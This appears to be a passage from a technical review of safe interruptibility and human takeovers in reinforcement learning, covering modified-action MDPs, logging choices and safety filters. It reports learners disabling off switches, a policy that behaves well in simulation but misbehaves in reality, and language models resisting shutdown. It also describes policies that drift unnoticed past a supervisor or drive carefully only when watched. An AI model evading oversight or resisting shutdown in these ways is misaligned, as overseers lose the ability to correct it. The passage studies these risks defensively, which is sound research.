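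The guarantee is hard to obtain on a real road. It requires a finite number of states, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions a supervisor would normally block. If the supervisor always prevents a crash, the learner can't find out what its own action would have done. One schedule that satisfies the proof enforces interruptions with probability θ_t = 1 − c/log t, where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the supervisor would still have to skip about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

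### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examined one such method, evolution strategies, which vary a policy's parameters and favour the versions that earn the most reward.

Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds one function to the usual description of states, actions and rewards:

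P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the machine carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. A takeover is one example, and a damaged motor is another. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which concerns drones, describes research on modified actions as the closest formal match to the interruptions it studies.

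A learner could avoid unwelcome modifications by moving to states where they are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch, or by choosing actions that don't trigger them. Langlois and Everitt worked out which algorithms give a learner an incentive to do either, and tested the algorithms in small simulated worlds.

| Algorithm | How it values what comes next | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
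| Q-learning | Best action in the next state | Left alone | Drank |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action drawn from its own policy | Left alone | Drank |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action actually carried out | Disabled | Avoided |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of whole runs | Disabled | Avoided |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if the machine always carried out the chosen action. Empirical Sarsa does not always have a solution to converge to. When it does, the solution accounts for modifications to later actions but not to the current one. Evolution strategies optimize the reward with all modifications included.

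The last two columns come from two grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made many later moves random. No algorithm behaved well in both. A learner that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, so a car trained this way would have no incentive to protect its steering.

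A third test used a flawed reward that was higher for misbehaviour. The learner chose between a simulated task and a real one with a higher reward. Before a real run, the supervisor simulated the policy and aborted the run if the policy misbehaved in the simulation.

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, misbehaved in both settings and were caught, which cost them 3.
- Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody intervened, and earned 1 for misbehaving.
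- Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in simulation and misbehaved in reality, earning 3. Honest behaviour in the real task would have earned 2.

Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms that earned the least reward may be preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. The test also shows that a learner can evade oversight without planning to deceive, since evolution strategies favour whatever scores well. But the test world had only three states, and its designers built in both the loophole and the means of exploiting it.

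### Which action the log stores

The same algorithm can train a policy that ignores takeovers or one that relies on them, depending on what the log records. Suppose the policy proposes steering 2° toward the edge of the road at step 50, but the human steers 10° away and the car moves back toward its lane.

The critic learns that steering away from the edge helps if the log stores the executed action, but that steering toward the edge helps if the log stores the proposed action with the same outcome. In the second case, even Q-learning would learn to rely on being rescued, because it would treat the takeover as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that storing the proposed action helps in the whisky task, since it would teach Q-learning that drinking leads to trouble.

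| Method | Stored for human-controlled steps | Direct signal about the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Executed action | None |
| RLIF | Executed action | −1 on the step before it |
| Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) | Both actions | +1 for the human's action, −1 for the proposal |

The critics in HIL-SERL and RLIF value the next state using the current policy's own action, as Virtual Sarsa does. In principle, this keeps the value estimates from assuming that the human will step in. But the machine never carried out the action the human rejected, so the critic has to estimate what it would have led to. If the estimate is too high, the mistake that led to the takeover appears harmless. Luo and colleagues' warning that long, successful takeovers can inflate HIL-SERL's values fits this explanation. PVP instead uses the supervisor's judgement to label the rejected action −1, which is not a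 measured outcome.

RLIF lowers the reward when the supervisor takes over, which creates an incentive to avoid takeovers under any of these algorithms. This includes Q-learning, which in theory is unaffected by overrides that change only its action. The penalty discourages the policy from relying on rescue, but it also rewards avoiding the supervisor's attention.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of storing actions when training with a safety filter: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposed action and the executed action. On a simulated drone, averaged over five algorithms with ten training runs each, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides.

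The researchers kept the filter on while measuring performance, so a policy could score well and still depend on it. Their result therefore does not show which action to store when the supervisor will eventually leave.

### Learners that came to rely on rescue

The clearest case with a human supervisor is the version of HACO without a takeover cost, which drove toward the edge of the road. Li and colleagues explain that HACO's value function scores the human and the policy driving together, so an action can score highly because the human will correct it. This is plausible but not certain, because a policy that had learned badly might also leave the road. Peng and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the behavior of a preliminary version of PVP that rewarded only human-controlled steps.

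*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It used a safety filter while training policies for several simulated agents moving among obstacles, then removed the filter. Without it, a policy trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes. The paper attributes this to action aliasing, in which the filter turns different proposed actions into the same safe action, so the learner can't tell which proposals were dangerous.

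The choice of algorithm made a large difference. A policy trained with IQL, which favours actions supported by the recorded data, collided in only 8.0% of episodes. But with 16 agents instead of three, both policies collided in every episode. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained no crowded near-collisions.

When an extra training step taught the policies to reproduce the filter's corrections, collisions fell to zero in the original setting and to between 2% and 13% with 16 agents. This supports learning from the corrections as well as from their results. However, human supervisors are less consistent than a filter, so the effect may not be the same size with human takeovers.

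A policy's reliance on being overridden is harmless if the protection stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind, provided the same filter stays on in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to cooperate with a filter and says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. In the shortcut example, the shortcut would be the right choice if the supervisor were permanent and perfectly reliable. A safety driver who will eventually leave the car does not meet that condition.

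### Evading or resisting the supervisor

Most of the evidence that learners prevent correction, as distinct from relying on rescue, comes from other kinds of systems. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found ways past a trained filter that was supposed to block its bad actions. In the grid worlds of *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), learners trained with standard methods did not accept shutdown or a change of goal, but learners trained with a modified goal did.

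*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, reviews experiments in which language models resisted shutdown. In one, models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. The paper concludes that such resistance is possible but does not claim that it is common. The experiments did not involve training on takeovers, so they don't show that takeover training causes resistance.

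Most of the policies described so far are unlikely to resist takeovers deliberately, because a small driving or manipulation policy has no means to influence its supervisor. A policy that controls only a steering angle and a speed can't disable the takeover button or persuade anyone to leave it alone. It could still learn to rely on rescue, which requires only that rescues happen predictably.

A policy trained only to avoid takeovers could also learn behaviour that escapes the supervisor's notice. In the running-total model of takeovers, a tolerant supervisor who looks back over too few steps never reacts to a slow, steady drift. The policy could settle into that drift without representing the supervisor at all. This possibility is theoretical, and the experiments with human supervisors did not test for it.

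The reply becomes weaker as the policy gains ways to affect supervision. A robot arm might block the camera its operator relies on. A car that senses whether the driver's hands are on the wheel could learn to drive carefully only when they are. An agent that can run code or send messages may be able to interfere with the override itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with.

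Developers can also introduce the problem by training many versions of a policy and keeping the one with the fewest takeovers. This selects on results under supervision, much as evolution strategies do, and can favour a version that escapes notice even if its training algorithm ignores takeovers. Choosing between versions by how they perform without a supervisor, in simulation or among simulated obstacles, would remove the advantage of escaping notice.
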